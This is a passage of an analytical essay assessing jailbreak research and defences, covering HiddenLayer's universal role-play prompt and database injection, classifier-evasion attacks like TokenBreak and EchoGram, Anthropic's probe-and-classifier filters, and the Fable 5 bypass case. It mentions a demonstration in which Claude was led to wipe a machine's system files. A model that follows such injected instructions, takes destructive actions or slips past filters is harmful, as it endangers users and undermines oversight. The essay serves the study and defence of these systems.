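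Other research from 2025 traced the transfer of jailbreaks to internal representations that different models share. If that is right, the same prompt could defeat two companies' models because both learned to interpret text in similar ways, even if the companies didn't make the same mistake in safety training. This would support Martin's remark to Forbes that the problem lies deep in the training data, but weaken the case against RLHF in particular, because models form many of these representations before RLHF begins.

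### From "bypassed" to "RLHF is at fault"

Every jailbreak shows that safety training failed to prevent a particular reply, but blaming RLHF requires showing that a different method would have done better under the same attack. A direct test would train copies of one base model with different safety methods and try the same prompts on each. HiddenLayer did not compare training methods. The 21 models it tested differ in size, data, age and vendor as well as in how their makers taught them to refuse.

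The differences HiddenLayer found between models make it harder to draw a general conclusion about training. Three models that reason before answering needed adjusted requests, and in later tests reasoning often helps. When Cisco switched on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast and changed nothing else, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell by about 45 percentage points. In the 23-model test, reasoning cut the template's success on Kimi K2.5 from 99.4 to 23.5 per cent but gave Gemini 2.5 Pro no protection. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* also reports that reasoning does not guarantee better security. Still, if one setting can change the success rate this much, these tests are not measuring the effect of RLHF alone.

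Greater ability alone did not protect models much. Davies showed data from a contest in which a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack. He attributed the large gains in resistance to targeted investment, either in separate classifiers or in additional training for robustness. He did not separate the effects of the two, so his account supports HiddenLayer's call for outside layers of defence but does not show that better training is futile.

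Some of HiddenLayer's targets had their own filters, so their failures can't be blamed on RLHF alone. FAR.AI's zeros also don't prove that Anthropic's or OpenAI's training is sound, because Timm and colleagues sent their prompts through the vendors' public interfaces, where a filter may have blocked requests the model would have answered.

Testing a model's own refusals separately from its outside filters requires access that outsiders rarely get. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had that access before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused requests from a test about evading screening when its outside biological classifiers were switched off. With the full safeguards on, every version refused all the requests, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported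 it, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request on the test even without the classifiers.

This case contains evidence for and against HiddenLayer's view. The model's own refusals were unreliable and a layer outside the model compensated for them, much as HiddenLayer would predict. But OpenAI repaired those refusals within about two weeks of giving SecureBio access, so the weakness was not inherent in the model. The test doesn't show how well the repaired version would resist a determined jailbreaker, and SecureBio's summary doesn't describe what OpenAI changed.

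The role-confusion researchers offer the best argument on HiddenLayer's side. They think current models resist attacks mainly by recognising familiar patterns, which fits HiddenLayer's point that developers cannot train a model on every attack. But this argument applies to any training that teaches patterns, with or without human ratings. The researchers also regard a model that reliably tracks who is speaking as a goal for future design and training, which is more hopeful than HiddenLayer's claim that models are incapable of truly monitoring themselves.

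### How useful a jailbroken model is

A jailbreak matters less if it also makes the model much less capable. Earlier research had found such a loss, known as the "jailbreak tax", but HiddenLayer did not measure it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, measured it using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice science questions. The study used ordinary questions with known answers as a stand-in for harmful ones, so that replies could be marked right or wrong.

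Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost on average 33.1 per cent of its normal score when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7 per cent. Jailbreaking lowered scores more on tasks that need several steps of reasoning than on recall of facts. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8 per cent on the most reasoning-heavy set of questions and 12 per cent on the least.

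Much of the difference between models came from encoded text, which the weaker ones often failed to decode. Jailbreaks built on role-play or injected instructions reduced performance by less than 10 per cent in every model above Haiku. HiddenLayer's universal prompt used role-play, and added encoding for the most harmful requests. Some of the 2025 models in its table may therefore have given poor answers to the requests that matter most, while a stronger model given the same prompt might lose little performance.

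Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of putting each question and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would, so a less careful attacker would do worse. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than guiding someone through a long procedure. In a preliminary trial on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40 per cent of its performance on average. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

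## Do external security layers solve the problem?

HiddenLayer has not always recommended a separate monitor. In its March 2024 write-up on Gemini, it suggested that Google fine-tune its models further, use special delimiters around the system's text and scan files for hidden instructions. It advised users to check the model's facts and to switch off the extension that let Gemini read their documents.

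In June, HiddenLayer's advice on KROP was mainly about how developers build applications. The company told them to give a model no more access than it needs and not to let it write database commands. The model should supply only the values, such as a name or a date, and a separate function should check them and insert them into a fixed template. HiddenLayer also recommended careful system prompts and, again, fine-tuning.

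By April 2025, HiddenLayer was arguing against retraining. In *Universal Bypass Discovery*, the companion post on Policy Puppetry for business readers, Kristin Sestito (2025) wrote that developers had two unappealing options. They could use more RLHF to suppress the attack, but this often becomes "whack-a-mole" because another trick soon works, and it may make the model worse at legitimate tasks. Or they could remove the relevant material from the training data, which had proved infeasible for other kinds of undesirable content. She concluded that companies need a monitor outside the model, such as HiddenLayer's, to detect attacks as they happen.

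Her complaint about retraining has some force, but OpenAI's quick repair of GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals suggests that retraining isn't always futile.

A bigger problem is that the list of options is incomplete. Developers can build their own filters, and anyone who builds an application can limit what the model may do, as HiddenLayer had recommended ten months earlier. A detector that learns from known attacks also needs updating as new ones appear, but its owner can update it without changing how the main model handles legitimate tasks.

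### The commercial objection

Some readers of *The Policy Puppetry Prompt* objected to the sales pitch. One called HiddenLayer's post an "advertorial", and another compared the company to a glass firm that hires people to smash windows. A third asked, more usefully, how the product would stop such an attack.

HiddenLayer offered little evidence on whether external security layers solve the problem. McCauley and colleagues included one image of the company's platform detecting Policy Puppetry, an attack that HiddenLayer had invented and could prepare for. In a guide to testing defences against prompt injection, HiddenLayer told buyers to look for a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate. It warned that detectors score misleadingly well on public test sets if their makers trained them on the same attacks. The guide gives neither rate for HiddenLayer's own detector, and a search found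 no published figures.

Buyers need to know both a detector's detection rate and its false-alarm rate because attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks but also flags 1 per cent of ordinary messages. Out of a million messages, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and flag about 10,000 harmless messages, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

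HiddenLayer's interest in selling a product is a reason to look for what the company left out, such as error rates and cheaper alternatives. It doesn't refute the company's argument, because people with nothing to sell can test how models and filters behave under attack. A reader can also accept that models need outside layers without accepting that customers should buy them from a security company. Much of the best evidence for outside layers comes from filters that AI developers built for their own models.

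### The developers' own filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's filters, a pair of classifiers that check the user's prompt and the model's answer as it appears. Anthropic's researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content, so that they could cover a new threat by changing the description. The system refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic and added 23 per cent to computing costs, which made it hard to use in practice.

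*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement for its original pair of classifiers. Attackers had got past the originals by splitting up a harmful request or disguising the answer, so the new system checks each answer together with its prompt.

The new system works in two stages. A probe of the protected model's internal activity watches every exchange at almost no cost. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

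final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The system used about 3.5 per cent as much computing power as the older design.

Testers then spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a method that got all eight answers in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One attack got more than five answers in that much detail.

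The older design had 13 failures that serious in 695,000 attempts. If the new system were no better, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 such failures on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The test is only modest evidence of greater robustness, while the reductions in cost and refusals are much clearer. Cunningham and colleagues also disclosed that experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

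On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, a probe reading the protected model's internal activity did almost as well as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. This counts against HiddenLayer's claim that models cannot truly monitor themselves, because the model's activity evidently contains much of the information needed to recognise dangerous content, even when the model goes on to answer. A security company that sees only the text going in and out of someone else's model cannot build such a probe. HiddenLayer advertises in one datasheet that its detector observes only a model's inputs, which helps keep customers' data private but rules out this kind of check.

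Adding a layer helps most when it fails on different attacks from the others. For two layers, A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Suppose a model's safety training and a filter each miss one attack in ten. One attack in a hundred gets past both if their failures are unrelated, but one in ten does if both miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked best.

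FAR.AI gives similar advice in a report that doesn't promote a competing filter. Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters on inputs and outputs that consider the whole conversation and can read common encodings. But they advise against relying on these filters alone, because indirect phrasing often gets past them. They also want developers to monitor the model's reasoning and internal activity, and to strengthen the instruction hierarchy through better training.

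FAR.AI attributes the strength of the best models in its test to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. This is plausible, but FAR.AI did not test how much each layer contributed by switching them off one at a time. Having layers is also not enough on its own. Yeung said in 2024 that Google screened Gemini's traffic in several layers, and a later Gemini model was still one of the two weaker ones in the test.

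These results support HiddenLayer's view that safety training is not enough on its own. They are weaker support for buying its separate security product, because customers of Anthropic or OpenAI already get the developer's filters with the model. A separate product is more useful to a company that runs an open model without filters or wants to enforce its own rules. For example, Anthropic's weapons classifiers would not stop a healthcare chatbot from giving medical advice against its owner's instructions.

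### Attacks on the filters

Some of the evidence against relying on filters comes from Yeung's own work. *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025) showed that small changes to a text can hide an attack from a protective classifier while leaving the text's meaning clear to the model behind it. The weakness depends on how the classifier divides text into tokens. Classifiers using one common method were not vulnerable, so developers can avoid this particular attack by choosing a classifier that uses that method.

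Five months later, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *EchoGram*, reported a way to flip a guardrail's verdict, so that the guardrail passes an attack or flags a harmless message. It worked on an older version of HiddenLayer's own classifier, on an unnamed commercial one and on Qwen3Guard, an open content-moderation model. HiddenLayer deserves credit for publishing a failure of its own technology. As with Policy Puppetry, though, the post gives examples instead of overall success rates. It also names GPT-4, Claude and Gemini as models that such guardrails protect, but shows no test of those vendors' filters.

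Schulz and Yeung explain that guardrails learn from sets of malicious and harmless examples, and that an attacker can exploit gaps in those sets. HiddenLayer makes a similar criticism of RLHF. This undermines the suggestion that a monitor can keep up with new attacks simply because it is outside the model.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic provided stronger evidence by running the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack against their own company's deployed classifiers. They used 25 harmful biology requests on each of three protected models. The classifiers let through 92 to 100 per cent of the exchanges, and the attack reduced the models' normal performance by less than 5 per cent. These figures are not success rates for the whole attack, because the model may still have refused in an exchange that the classifier let through. Even so, they are a reason not to treat 1,700 hours of mostly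 human testing as proof that a filter is secure.

An automated search of this kind needs repeated access to the live model, which gives the developer a chance to notice it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and combines this with monitoring meant to shut down successful attacks quickly. Watching an account over time could catch an attacker whose individual messages all pass the classifier, but Anthropic gives no figures for how often this works.

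### Limiting what a model can do

A developer can also make a harmful action impossible, whether or not anyone recognises the attack. In the KROP demonstration, HiddenLayer's fixed template would have left no place for the command that deleted the employee table. A read-only database account would also have blocked the deletion, whatever the model wrote.

Several Hacker News commenters preferred external security layers to improving a model's refusals. One suggested restricting the model to a list of approved commands. Another replied that people would soon be using language models to write those lists too. A third argued that developers should treat all model input and output as "tainted", as careful programmers already treat text from strangers.

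HiddenLayer didn't report repeating its attacks with these limits in place. For the database, the reasoning is simple enough to be convincing without a test, provided the function that checks the values has no flaws. The same reasoning applies to the recorded demonstration in which Claude wiped a machine's system files. The command would have failed if the account running Claude hadn't had permission to change those files.

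Permission limits have two serious weaknesses. They don't prevent harm that consists of text, such as instructions for a weapon, because producing text is the application's purpose. They also don't prevent misuse of permissions the application needs. If an assistant must read a user's files and send emails, an attacker might get it to email the files to the wrong person without exceeding its permissions. Tighter limits would prevent this but make the assistant less useful.

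For agents, permission limits are still the best place to start, because they cap the damage when the model and its filters both fail. Chatbots that only produce text need to rely more on training and filters.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a single reported bypass led to the suspension of one of the best-defended AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with cybersecurity classifiers deliberately set to block many harmless requests. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

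The order followed a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, to review the report. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable had refused to review flawed code for security problems but had agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended", in a passage the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. She also said Anthropic was not paying her.

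Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow, non-universal" and said other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying the government's standard across the industry would halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the report down. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, so few people could check either account.

Those accounts also differ on whether the researchers bypassed a guardrail. Moussouris denied it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that they did, and adds that in one case Fable produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company considered the bypass minor because it affected only a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

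The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* described the fix as a single filter tuned to block one technique. HiddenLayer had criticised retraining as whack-a-mole, and this fix takes the same approach with an external layer.

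Anthropic acknowledged that, with the fix, the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, although Fable's users could still get an answer from the older Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but her second prediction was at least partly right. She later criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in the way of people trying to repair software.

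One bypass proves that a safeguard can fail, which Anthropic had already conceded when it launched Fable. To judge how much a particular failure matters, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
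- how easily other people can find or obtain it

These companies would help write the scale for judging their own failures, but the criteria are sensible. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique scores low on the first two. Policy Puppetry scores high for availability because HiddenLayer published it. It would also have scored high for breadth and ease of use in April 2025, if HiddenLayer's description was accurate. Nobody can score how far it took an attacker beyond existing tools, because HiddenLayer reported no comparison of the models' answers with information that was already easy to find.
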